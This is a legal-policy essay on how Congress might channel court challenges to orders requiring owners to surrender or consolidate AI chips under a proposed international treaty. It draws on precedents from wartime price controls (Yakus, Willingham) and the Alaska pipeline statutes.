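# Sending legal challenges to AI chip surrender orders to a single court

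## Orders to surrender AI chips and the lawsuits they would meet

An exclusive-review provision is a clause in a statute that lets only a named court, or a named level of court, hear challenges to a government action. Congress has written such clauses since at least the Second World War, usually so that a programme could start before lawsuits stalled it. It has used them for wartime price controls, an Alaskan oil pipeline, the rescue of bankrupt railroads and the forced sale of TikTok. Congress would probably consider another if the United States joined an international agreement to gather privately owned AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use to train and run large AI models, into monitored facilities. A government order requiring an owner to declare, move, hand over or destroy these chips (a "chip order") would draw lawsuits almost at once. No US statute authorises such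 an order and no court has ruled on one, so any forecast of how it would fare has to be inferred from other fields of law.

### What a chip order would require

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

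The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip. Its consolidation rules apply to any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips that together exceed 16 H100-equivalents and are in one place, share fast network links or work on the same jobs. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that much hardware, but many institutions do. MIRI's *Summary* compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, and three standard eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed it. A US order that followed the draft would therefore cover far more owners than the few companies that train the largest models.

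Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find its covered clusters, move them into facilities declared to an international technical body, and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. States could not let owners split a cluster to get below the threshold. Later transfers would need 14 days' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the body certified its destruction.

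Under a surrender order, a large data centre could stay in place and in private hands while inspectors monitor what its chips do. A smaller cluster might have to move to a larger facility, with the owner keeping remote access. Scher and colleagues do not consider this overly onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. A judge might be more concerned, because an owner who moves servers to someone else's building keeps title to them but loses possession.

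Destruction comes up only later, as a response to violations. Under the dispute procedure, as MIRI summarises it, the treaty's governing council could require a state to give up AI hardware after confirming a breach. According to the drafters' notes, consolidating chips would also make them easier to "disable" if a state kept violating the agreement. Another version of the notes, on the website If Anyone Builds It, has "destroy" instead. The difference would matter in court, because a disabled chip could be switched back on if its owner won. Both passages concern states that break the treaty, so a US order to destroy a compliant owner's chips would go further than the draft.

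Scher and colleagues also sketch a staged alternative to the single 120-day deadline. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under the regime in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that. They concede that staging gives states more chances to hide chips. Staging also has a legal drawback that they do not discuss, because the companies best able to litigate would face the earliest and shortest deadline.

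A treaty of this kind binds states, so Congress would have to impose the duties on American owners by statute. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. They also suggest that the government might consolidate the chips through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays for it.

### Proposals as of late 2026

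As of early December 2026, no government or legislature appears to have proposed anything similar. The closest bills in Congress cover AI systems or new buildings, not chips that people already own.

The closest proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident, such as unintended conduct by the system that kills ten or more people. Nearly the reverse of a destruction order, it would require the company to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wants it passed before the current Congress ends, but it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

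Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a more sweeping bill in September. It would ban superintelligence and pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). According to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new federal agency would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Destroying such a system might well involve hardware, but the summary contains nothing about owners surrendering chips. Sanders had earlier introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres.

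Diplomacy has not gone further, and neither of two agreements between the United States and China concerns who holds the chips. In September the countries agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). President Trump also told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI (quoted in Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

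### Who would sue, and over what

Cloud companies own the largest clusters and would have the most to lose. They could argue that the agency had exceeded its statute or had given no good reason for its threshold. They could also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking, and requiring companies to hand over servers looks much the same.

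A takings claim, however, usually wins the owner compensation without delaying the government. The Supreme Court explained in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts need not block a taking if the owner can obtain compensation afterwards. Owners with large claims against the federal government seek that compensation in a separate court, the Court of Federal Claims. To delay a chip order, an owner would have to argue that the order is unlawful even if the government pays.

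Small owners, such as university labs and start-ups, would more often dispute whether the order covers them at all. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and whether two groups of servers form one cluster can depend on the speed of the cable between them. An owner with 20 chips and a plausible argument that the right count is 15 will want a hearing before handing them over.

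Lenders could also sue, because companies borrow against their chips. Moving the chips may breach a loan agreement, and destroying them eliminates the lender's collateral. Lenders could cite *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), in which the Supreme Court required the government to pay suppliers whose liens it had made worthless. Customers who rent computing time would have a weaker claim, because the government does not normally owe compensation when a lawful order keeps a company from fulfilling its contracts with others. Some would sue anyway, particularly if a hospital or laboratory lost a service it relied on.

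States could challenge the orders as chip owners, through their public universities. They would have a separate constitutional objection if the federal government ordered state police to help find chips, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress may not compel state officers to run a federal programme.

### The ordinary path of a suit

If Congress authorised chip orders but said nothing about judicial review, challengers would use the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute for suing federal agencies. The APA covers final decisions by agencies, and the President is not an agency for this purpose. If he signed the order himself, owners would sue the officials who carried it out.

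The case would start in a federal district court, and the owner would have considerable choice of court because venue rules generally let a plaintiff sue a federal agency where the agency is located, where the events or property are, or where the plaintiff resides. Chip owners are spread across the country, so suits could begin in many of the 94 federal districts at once, and each owner would look for a sympathetic judge.

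In principle, plaintiffs would have six years to sue, the general limit for suits against the federal government. Under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), that period starts only when the agency's action injures the particular plaintiff, so a company that bought its first cluster in the rule's tenth year could still challenge the rule.

An owner facing a 10-day or 120-day deadline would immediately ask for temporary relief, a court order suspending the government's action until the case is decided. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours. It lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it, so a single ruling could outlast the first stage of the staged timetable. The owner could then seek a preliminary injunction by showing that it is likely to win on the merits and likely to suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour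 a pause. The APA also allows courts to postpone the effective date of an agency action. Irreparable harm would probably be the most contested issue. Courts do not usually count lost money as irreparable, so an owner whose chips are about to be shredded would have a much easier argument than one who complains of downtime during a move.

The side that loses on a preliminary injunction may appeal without waiting for a final judgment. If the judge grants the injunction, the government would also ask the court of appeals, and then the Supreme Court, to lift it during the appeal. The district judge would normally decide whether the surrender order was lawful only after that, and the decision would start a second round of appeals.

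Litigation over birthright citizenship shows how long such challenges can take. President Trump signed an executive order restricting it on 20 January 2025, and several district courts blocked the order nationwide. Three courts of appeals refused to intervene, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, and the government went to the Supreme Court. The justices heard argument on 15 May and ruled on 27 June in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025). The ruling came 158 days after the order was signed, longer than the 120 days the draft treaty allows for the entire consolidation, and it decided only how far the injunctions could reach, not whether the order was lawful.

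### What *Trump v. CASA* changed

Before *Trump v. CASA*, a single district judge could block the government from applying a policy to anyone in the country. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gives federal courts their power to issue injunctions, does not authorise injunctions broader than necessary to give the parties complete relief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026). If one university won an injunction against a chip surrender order, its own servers would be protected, but the government could go on collecting everyone else's.

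Two routes to wider relief survived. One is the class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Within two weeks of *CASA*, a federal judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a nationwide class to challenge the same executive order. Chip owners would fit less easily into a single class than newborn children, because a cloud company with 100,000 chips that stay put and a lab with 24 that must move have different complaints.

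The other route is a suit under the APA, which requires courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that breaks the law. Courts have long read this as a power to vacate a rule for everyone, a practice the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog traces back decades. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the APA grants that power. The blog notes that the *CASA* majority put the question aside in a footnote. The justices also left it open in *United States v. Texas* (2023), according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act*, although Justice Gorsuch doubted that Congress had meant to create such a sweeping remedy. Lower courts have mostly continued the practice, to judge by Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief*, which describes a ruling that judges may still set a rule aside for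 everyone, even on a preliminary basis.

If the agency ran the chip programme through one general rule for every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a single district judge could probably still suspend that rule nationwide. If it instead sent each owner a separate order, a ruling for one owner would leave the other orders in force, but the courts might face hundreds of cases.

### Five devices in an exclusive-review provision

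Congress can replace most of this path by statute. An exclusive-review provision can combine up to five devices, though few statutes use all five.

A statute can send every challenge to a single *named court* instead of the district courts. Under the Kill Switch bill, a company that receives a shutdown order may petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal court of appeals in Washington that Congress most often picks for this work. That removes the choice of judge and one layer of appeal. But the bill provides only that the company "may request review" there. It does not make that court's jurisdiction exclusive, and it does not mention customers or lenders, who might try a district court instead.

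A *filing deadline* gives challengers weeks or months to sue instead of six years. The Kill Switch bill allows 60 days. If the deadline is jurisdictional, courts cannot excuse a late filing and the parties cannot waive the limit. A claim-processing deadline is less strict, because the government can forfeit it by failing to object and judges may sometimes extend it for good reason.

A *limit on permitted claims* narrows what challengers may argue. Congress might allow chip owners to argue only that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the agency's powers. A lab could then claim that the order deprived it of due process, but not that the agency had chosen a threshold of 16 without adequate reasons.

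With a *limit on temporary relief*, the order stays in force while the case goes on. The lab would ship its servers on the due date and get them back if it won a year later. Congress could forbid courts to suspend the order or let only the named court do so. The Kill Switch bill has a weaker version of this limit. A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but asking does not suspend the order. The D.C. Circuit could still suspend it. A complete ban on suspension is much harder to defend when the order is to destroy the chips, since a later victory cannot restore them.

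The last device is a *bar on enforcement defences*, which stops someone whom the government prosecutes or fines for disobeying an order from arguing that the order was invalid. Ordinarily, they can make that argument. Suppose the lab keeps its servers after the 60 days pass and the government seeks penalties. Under a bar, the judge in the penalty case would decide only whether the lab had disobeyed. Without one, the lab could bypass the named court and raise the same arguments later before a different judge, though it would risk penalties in the meantime. The Kill Switch bill contains no such bar, but it sets those penalties at up to $20 million a day.

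## Wartime price controls and the Emergency Court of Appeals

Congress used all five devices at once in the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942. President Roosevelt signed it on 30 January, less than eight weeks after Pearl Harbor, when officials feared that military spending would set off runaway inflation. The Act gave the Office of Price Administration (OPA), which he had created the year before, power to set maximum prices and rents, and made wilful overcharging a crime. OPA's leaders drafted the bill. *Yakus and the Administrative State* (Conde and Greve, 2019) recounts that a House committee later concluded from the drafters' files that they had wanted, as far as possible, to give the agency's head "final and non-reviewable power".

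Congress had watched utility companies delay rate orders through litigation. The U.S. Supreme Court later explained that Congress did not want price controls to depend on suits in 85 district courts and then appeals in 11 courts of appeals. The sponsors of a chip statute would have much the same worry.

### The route for a challenge

A seller who thought a price ceiling was unlawful had to take these steps in order:

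1. File a protest with the Price Administrator, the head of OPA, within 60 days of the regulation's issue, with written evidence attached. A later protest could rely only on grounds that had arisen after the 60 days.
2. Wait for a response. The Administrator had 30 days from the protest or 90 days from the regulation's issue, whichever ended later, to grant the protest, deny it, set a hearing or invite more evidence.
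3. File a complaint with the Emergency Court of Appeals within 30 days of a denial.
4. Ask the Supreme Court to take the case, which it could decline to do.

The ceiling stayed in force during the challenge. Section 204(c) denied the Emergency Court power "to issue any temporary restraining order or interlocutory decree" against a regulation. A final judgment against a regulation took effect only after 30 days or, if the losing side went to the Supreme Court, once that Court had finished with the case. Section 204(d) denied every other court, including state courts, "jurisdiction or power to consider the validity" of a price regulation. That clause barred challengers from bringing an ordinary suit in a district court and, as the Supreme Court later held, from raising a regulation's invalidity as a defence in enforcement proceedings.

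The limit on permitted claims was the mildest of the five devices. The Emergency Court could set aside a regulation that was unlawful, arbitrary or capricious, which is close to the usual test under today's APA. But challengers had to argue from the record made before OPA. If they had evidence they could not reasonably have offered earlier, the court could only refer it to the Administrator. A defendant in an enforcement case could still argue that the Act itself was unconstitutional.

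At the second step, the Administrator could meet the deadline without deciding anything, because an invitation to submit more evidence counted as a timely response.

The Chief Justice staffed the new court with three or more sitting federal judges of his choice (Federal Judicial Center, *Emergency Court of Appeals, 1942-1962*). *Crumbs of Judicial Relief* (Duryea, 2022) describes Chief Justice Harlan Fiske Stone's first choices, Fred Vinson, Albert Maris and Calvert Magruder, as known supporters of the New Deal. Within days, OPA's general counsel had sent them draft rules of procedure. Duryea argues that the court's structure and judges did more than the legal test to make it deferential. A chip statute that named the D.C. Circuit would not create a hand-picked court, because several presidents have appointed the judges there and no one picks them for a particular programme.

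### The beef cases

Two of the Supreme Court's main rulings on the Act concerned a regulation of 10 December 1942 that capped wholesale beef prices. To satisfy farmers, Congress had largely kept OPA from capping the price of live cattle. Cattle prices continued to rise, and independent meat dealers complained that they could no longer cover their costs.

In *Lockerty v. Phillips* (1943), New Jersey dealers skipped the protest procedure and asked a federal district court to stop the local US attorney from prosecuting them. The court dismissed the suit on 29 March. The Supreme Court heard argument on 3 May and unanimously affirmed a week later. The Court reasoned that because the Constitution lets Congress decide whether to create lower federal courts, Congress may also decide which of them can issue injunctions against a price regulation. Conde and Greve found in Stone's papers that his colleagues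 agreed to the quick opinion on condition that it leave open whether a dealer on trial could contest the regulation.

Albert Yakus, the president of a Boston meat company, was already raising that question. A grand jury had indicted him on 24 February 1943, about two weeks after the 60-day protest period ended. At trial he offered evidence that the ceiling forced dealers like him to sell at a loss. The judge excluded the evidence as irrelevant, the jury convicted him, and Yakus received a $1,000 fine and six months in prison. In *Yakus v. United States*, decided on 27 March 1944, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three.

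Stone, writing for the majority, began with the text, which denied every other court power to "consider the validity" of a regulation. He read this to cover a judge in a criminal trial as well as a judge hearing a dealer's request for an injunction. A Senate committee report supported this reading, because the committee had said that enforcement courts could rule on the validity of the statute but had not said the same of regulations.

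He also thought that the exclusive procedure gave dealers due process, meaning a fair opportunity to be heard. Sixty days was not unreasonably short in wartime, the Court had accepted shorter periods in other fields, and the Administrator could allow more time for evidence. The Emergency Court could correct any legal error the Administrator made.

Stone's argument depended mostly on his next premise, that someone who ignores an available remedy can complain about it only if it could not have given him due process under any circumstances. Yakus had never filed a protest, and the Court would not assume that the Administrator would have treated one unfairly or refused to suspend the ceiling while he considered it. Yakus therefore could not rely on what might have gone wrong if he had protested.

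Stone also distinguished *Ex parte Young* (1908), in which the Court had objected to laws that people could test only by breaking them and risking ruinous penalties. He reasoned that the Act did not require anyone to sell anything. A dealer could stop selling beef, file a protest and wait without committing a crime.

Stone reasoned that Congress could ban temporary relief because courts had never been required to grant preliminary injunctions, even to prevent irreparable harm. Congress had to choose between risking inflation and burdening sellers whose challenges might later succeed, and it was free to burden the sellers. Finally, he saw no constitutional objection to having one body decide whether the regulation was valid and a criminal court decide only whether the defendant had broken it.

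The majority left open whether a defendant could object to a regulation that was unconstitutional on its face, and whether the government could convict someone who was still diligently pursuing a protest.

### The dissents in *Yakus*

Justice Owen Roberts thought the review was meaningless because the Act was so vague. It required the Administrator to set prices that were, in his judgment, "generally fair and equitable" and served a long list of purposes. Roberts argued that this standard permitted "any conceivable policy", so no court could show that the Administrator had exceeded it. He called the proceedings in the Emergency Court "a solemn farce". He also objected that the majority had not limited its ruling to the war power.

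This objection would be weaker against a chip statute with a numerical threshold. A court can check whether a cluster exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, while courts had no comparable way to check whether a beef price was generally fair. But if Congress let an agency set the threshold based on its own judgment of the danger, Roberts's objection would apply again.

Justice Wiley Rutledge, joined by Justice Frank Murphy, accepted that Congress could keep a case away from a court. But he denied that Congress could send a criminal case to a court and order the judge to enforce a regulation without asking whether it was lawful. He thought that would let Congress bypass the Constitution and force the courts to take part. He saw the problem as one of judicial independence as well as fairness to Yakus.

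Rutledge also disputed the majority's claim that the scheme was familiar. Stone had cited older statutes on railways, stockyards and radio. Rutledge described the procedure under the 1942 Act as "trimmed almost to the bone of due process", whereas under the 1906 railway statute, for example, a company got a full hearing, could go to court at once and could ask for a temporary injunction. No earlier law had combined a summary procedure, a short deadline, a ban on temporary relief and criminal trials in which the defendant could not contest the rule.

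He still accepted that Congress could bar the defence in a criminal case if the separate procedure allowed evidence, cross-examination and argument, and if the deadline was long enough that missing it showed a real choice to give up the claim.

More than 15 months after OPA issued the beef regulation, other dealers who had filed protests still had no ruling from any court on whether it was valid. This delay supports the dissenters on one important point. The majority assumed that a protest might have saved Yakus, which was possible but unlikely. Nathaniel Nathanson, an OPA lawyer who had helped plan the defence of the Act, later co-wrote an article suggesting that the wartime emergency was a "more realistic answer" to the complaint about temporary relief than the Administrator's supposed willingness to grant it.

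### *Willingham* and civil enforcement

The Supreme Court decided *Bowles v. Willingham* on the same day. Mrs Willingham owned three apartments in Macon, Georgia, and OPA proposed to lower her rents to match those of similar apartments nearby. She sued in a Georgia state court before OPA issued the order. The Administrator then sued in federal court to stop her case and make her comply, but the district judge held the rent provisions unconstitutional.

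The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one, with Roberts dissenting. It held that Congress could shut out state courts as well as federal ones, and that OPA could cut rents without first hearing the landlords, provided that a court could review the order afterwards. Quoting an earlier tax case, the Court said that where only property is at stake, "mere postponement of the judicial enquiry is not a denial of due process". It also said that OPA had not taken the apartments, because the Act did not require anyone to rent them out.

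Rutledge concurred this time. In civil cases, he would let Congress limit owners to a single chance to contest a regulation if the regulation was not invalid on its face, the procedure for contesting it was adequate, and the problem was serious enough to justify a special route. He found these conditions met, though he said the procedure was barely adequate.

Two of the three dissenters in *Yakus* accepted that defendants could be barred from challenging the validity of price controls in enforcement cases if the consequences were civil. Congress would therefore have firmer support for a similar bar if it enforced chip orders through civil fines than if it threatened owners with prison.

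### Changes in 1944

Rutledge lost in court but soon had some success in Congress. The Stabilization Extension Act, signed on 30 June 1944, three months after *Yakus*, prolonged price control for a year and changed the review procedure. Conde and Greve, who credit his dissent, list the main changes:

- Sellers could protest at any time, and the 60-day limit disappeared.
- A judge could pause an enforcement case while the Emergency Court reviewed the regulation.
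- If that court found the regulation invalid, the defendant had a complete defence.
- A challenger could ask for an order requiring OPA to stop delaying and decide.

The third change ruled out an extreme position the government had taken in *Yakus*. Solicitor General Charles Fahy had argued that OPA could prosecute someone for breaking a regulation even after the Emergency Court struck it down, as long as the sale came before the ruling.

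Roosevelt said that the amendments would make it "somewhat harder to hold the line" on prices, but he signed them. Duryea finds that they increased the number of protests without seriously impeding the agency. Congress kept the single court and the ban on temporary relief. Price control continued without the filing deadline and the strict bar on enforcement defences, which suggests that those two devices had mattered less to the programme than the two Congress kept. The evidence is limited, however, because the war in Europe ended less than a year after the amendments.

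### Caseload, speed and results

Vinson hurried to hire a clerk because he expected a "flood of protests", but by September 1944, more than two years after the court opened, Maris counted only 160 filings. Maris and Magruder credited patriotism, while Duryea suspects that cost and OPA's internal procedure also deterred people. The judges travelled around the country to hear cases, which made distance less of an obstacle.

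In the year to mid-1945, the Emergency Court received 93 appeals, while OPA filed about 28,000 enforcement cases in the federal district courts. Judge Claude McColloch of Oregon asked how 93 decisions could produce uniformity across so many cases.

Duryea counted 109 decisions issued before Japan's formal surrender in September 1945. The government won outright in 86 of them, or 79 percent. In the others, the court gave the challenger some relief or told OPA to reconsider. Challengers had some success in only 2 of the first 29 cases, decided in 1942 and 1943, but in about a quarter of the cases decided in 1944.

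Conde and Greve give a much lower figure. Using a history of the agency by Harvey Mansfield and others, they report that by February 1947 the court had set aside the Administrator's decisions in 30 of 397 cases, or under 8 percent. The two figures cover different periods, and Duryea also counts partial victories and orders to reconsider. Conde and Greve regard the court as a formality, whereas Duryea argues it was never a rubber stamp. Her numbers show that owners could win individual disputes. But Mansfield's history describes most of OPA's losses as peripheral, and Duryea agrees that the judges would not endanger the system as a whole.

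The court was slow to resolve the dispute that mattered most to the meat trade. OPA combined the beef protests and asked for more evidence. One slaughterer, who was also facing prosecution, asked the Emergency Court to make OPA decide. Before the court ruled, the government announced a subsidy for some slaughterers, and OPA then denied all the protests and made the challengers start again. OPA denied the new round of protests on 21 June 1944, more than 18 months after it issued the regulation. The court heard the cases that October and decided them in 1945. The independent packers lost, but Armour, one of the largest meat companies in the country, won an order requiring OPA to reconsider, after litigation that few small dealers could have afforded.

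Exclusive review thus kept the beef ceiling in force for over two years without a quick ruling on whether it was lawful. Most of the delay came from the protest stage, which the agency controlled. If Congress wanted chip orders to take effect quickly and a court to rule on them promptly, it could omit that stage. The AI Kill Switch Act does this by letting companies go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

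District judges mostly cooperated. In a sample of 64 cases, Duryea found 17 rulings against OPA, many of them on matters that the Act left to district courts, such as whether to grant the agency an injunction. A few judges went beyond those matters. One in Georgia held in 1943 that he had to consider a rent regulation's validity despite section 204(d). Another in Indiana struck down the whole Act in a suit that a landlord and his tenant had contrived, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling because the parties had no real dispute.

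### Applying the price-control cases to chips

The government would cite *Yakus* and *Willingham* to defend almost any exclusive-review provision for chips. Both cases support using a single court and a short deadline. For three reasons, they are weaker authority for combining these with a ban on temporary relief and a bar on defences in enforcement proceedings.

The ruling may be a weaker precedent for a chip order because it was made during a war. Stone mentioned the emergency repeatedly in explaining why the Act was reasonable, but he never said that the ruling applied only in wartime, as several district judges did when they upheld the Act. After Japan surrendered, McColloch called the exclusive-jurisdiction clause "one of the most extreme in the history of the American judiciary" and wanted the courts to reconsider it. Justice Lewis Powell raised a similar doubt in *Adamo Wrecking Co.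 v. United States* (1978). Lawyers defending a chip order would reply that superintelligence could be as dangerous as a war. A judge might accept that, but the government would have to prove the danger, whereas the danger of the war was common knowledge in 1942.

Judges may also be less willing to defer now. *Emergency Oversight* (2025), the published version of Duryea's study, describes courts during the COVID-19 pandemic as "far more interventionist" towards agencies than the wartime courts. Since *McLaughlin v. McKesson* (2025), defendants in civil enforcement cases can normally dispute an agency's reading of a statute unless Congress has ruled that out. A chip statute would therefore need a clause about as explicit as section 204(d) to prevent such challenges.

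Another difference is that a chip owner could not avoid the order by leaving the market. Yakus could stop selling beef and Mrs Willingham could stop renting out apartments, and the Court relied on this choice in both cases. A surrender order requires the owner to act, so a university lab could not comply by switching its servers off, and under the draft treaty it could not split the cluster either. It would have to hand over the chips before any court ruled or risk penalties by keeping them, which is much closer to the dilemma in *Ex parte Young*.

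A bar modelled on the 1942 Act would still leave some small owners a defence. The criminal court in *Yakus* could not consider whether the regulation was valid, but it decided whether the defendant had broken it. If a chip rule covered every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a lab facing penalties could presumably still argue that it had only 15. It might lose that argument if the agency had already sent it an individual order classifying its servers as a covered cluster, because the lab would then be challenging the order itself.

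The last difference is how much harm a later court victory could repair. A price ceiling costs the seller money while it lasts, and the agency can raise or lift it at any time. A dealer who went bankrupt in 1943 gained little from a ruling in 1945, but dealers who survived could charge more once the ceiling rose. An order to move servers is roughly comparable to a price ceiling, but an owner whose chips the government had destroyed could win only money, which might not buy replacements if the treaty also restricted new chips. *Willingham* allowed the government to act first only if the later review was adequate, and neither wartime case involved property that would no longer exist when the review took place.

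## Pipeline statutes: Trans-Alaska in 1973 and Mountain Valley in 2023

Congress limited judicial review of wartime price controls before anyone had sued over them, but it acted on the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline and the Mountain Valley gas pipeline after environmental groups had won in court. For both pipelines, Congress also approved the project, which left opponents little to argue in any court. The two episodes are good evidence of how quickly Congress can end litigation, but weaker evidence of what an exclusive-review provision achieves by itself.

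### The lawsuit that stopped the Alaska pipeline

Oil companies found a very large field at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's north coast, in 1968. They planned a 789-mile pipeline to the port of Valdez, with about 641 miles on federal land. The Mineral Leasing Act of 1920 limited a pipeline's strip of federal land to the width of the pipe plus 25 feet on each side, or 54 feet in this case. The builders needed another 46 to 146 feet along most of the route for heavy machinery to pass beside the trench. They asked the Department of the Interior for a separate permit to use the extra land during construction.

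Three environmental groups, led by the Wilderness Society, sued the Secretary of the Interior on 26 March 1970. They argued that the extra permit broke the width limit. They also relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a law less than three months old that required agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction four weeks later, and it stayed in force for almost 28 months. During that time the Department wrote a six-volume environmental impact statement, and the Secretary announced that he would grant the permits. The judge then lifted the injunction and dismissed the case.

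The D.C. Circuit reversed the district court on 9 February 1973. Judge Wright (1973), in *Wilderness Society v. C B Morton*, acknowledged that stopping the project would cost Alaska jobs and revenue, but held that Congress had fixed the width of the pipeline right-of-way and only Congress could change it. The court did not decide whether the impact statement was adequate, partly because the width limit would stop the project anyway. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April.

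Amending the width limit would therefore not have been enough. The groups could have returned to court with their NEPA claims, and the pipeline's supporters feared that litigating them would take years.

### Section 203(d), clause by clause

Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska proposed a statute to end the environmental litigation. The Senate split 49–49 on the proposal, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Gravel later told Eye on the Arctic that the decision was Alaska's most significant since statehood (*What environmentalists won by losing the Trans-Alaska Pipeline battle*, 2017). President Nixon signed the Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act on 16 November 1973, a month into the Arab oil embargo.

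The same legislation relaxed the width limit and directed officials to issue every permit the pipeline needed. Section 203(d), now in the U.S. Code's *Title 43—Public Lands*, dealt with the courts. It first ended environmental review by letting officials act "without further action under" NEPA, so challengers could no longer argue that the impact statement had neglected a route through Canada.

The section then barred courts from reviewing the permits "under any law" unless a challenger argued that the section itself was invalid, that an official's action would deny constitutional rights, or that the action exceeded the authority the Act conferred. Challengers therefore could not bring the usual APA claim that an official had acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence.

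Challengers had 60 days to file. The period for claims that the section was invalid ran from enactment and ended on 15 January 1974. For the other claims, it ran from the date of the official action. The Secretary granted the main right-of-way on 23 January, so anyone challenging the section's validity had to sue before it was granted.

The Act gave exclusive jurisdiction to "a United States district court," which shut out state courts but did not pick a single federal court. The ordinary venue rules still applied, so one group could have sued in Washington and another in Anchorage, and the two judges might have disagreed. Congress had been more specific in 1971, when it settled Alaska Native land claims and sent challenges to that settlement to the federal district court in Alaska, under a clause now in the U.S. Code's *§ 1609. Limitation of actions*.

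The clause on temporary relief barred courts from blocking the issuance of a permit except as part of a final judgment, which would have prevented a repeat of the 1970 injunction. It was narrower than the 1942 ban on temporary relief, because a challenger in 1974 might have argued that a judge could still temporarily halt construction once the Secretary had issued the permit.

Appeals went straight from the district court to the Supreme Court. As passed, the section also required the district court to hear a challenge as early as possible and ahead of its other cases. Congress removed that priority in 1984, in a law that repealed dozens of similar rules and let judges set the order of most civil cases. In 1988 it ended the right of direct appeal, in a law that gave the justices control over nearly all their docket. The losing side still cannot go to a court of appeals, and can now only ask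 the Supreme Court to take the case.

A chip statute copied from the current text would therefore usually leave the final ruling to one district judge, in a district the plaintiff had chosen. That could hurt the government as easily as it could hurt owners. The Act offers no guidance on barring defences to enforcement, because it gave companies permission to build and did not order anyone to surrender anything.

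### Construction, and the lawsuits that did not come

Apparently nobody sued under section 203(d). The best evidence is the January 1975 oral argument in *Alyeska Pipeline Service Company v. The Wilderness Society*, a Supreme Court case about whether the pipeline company owed the environmental groups their legal fees. The groups' lawyer, Dennis Flannery, told the justices that there had been "no further dispute" since the Act and that construction was under way. He could speak only for his clients, but they had led the litigation and had the most reason to continue it. They had little left to argue, because the Act had amended the width limit and ended their NEPA claims.

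Crews started on the supply road in April 1974 and laid the first pipe in March 1975. Oil entered the line on 20 June 1977, 43 months after Nixon signed the Act. Before that, the fight in court and in Congress had lasted almost 44 months.

It is less clear how much of those 44 months was due to the lawsuit. Flannery argued that his clients had caused hardly any delay, because the oil companies had not been ready to build. Their early plans put only about 5 percent of the overland pipe above ground, and hot oil in buried pipe can thaw frozen ground until it slumps. The final design put about 55 percent above ground. Robert Jordan, the company's lawyer, replied that officials had spotted the thawing problem in 1969, before anyone sued. *Transporting North Slope Gas to Market* (1977), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, concludes that the litigation delayed construction but also led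 to crucial changes in the design. If so, passing a version of section 203(d) in 1970 would have saved less time than the dates suggest, or produced a worse pipeline.

### The Alaska gas statutes

Congress did name a single court for a second pipeline, which was to carry Alaska's natural gas. The Alaska Natural Gas Transportation Act of 1976 set a deadline for each step in choosing the project. The Federal Power Commission compared three competing proposals, other agencies and the public commented, the President chose one, and Congress had 60 days to approve his choice by joint resolution. *Transporting North Slope Gas to Market* explains that opponents could then sue only in the D.C. Circuit, and only over violations of constitutional rights or actions that exceeded statutory authority. Congress's approval also settled conclusively that the environmental impact statement was adequate. The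 court had 90 days to decide a claim, unless the Constitution required longer.

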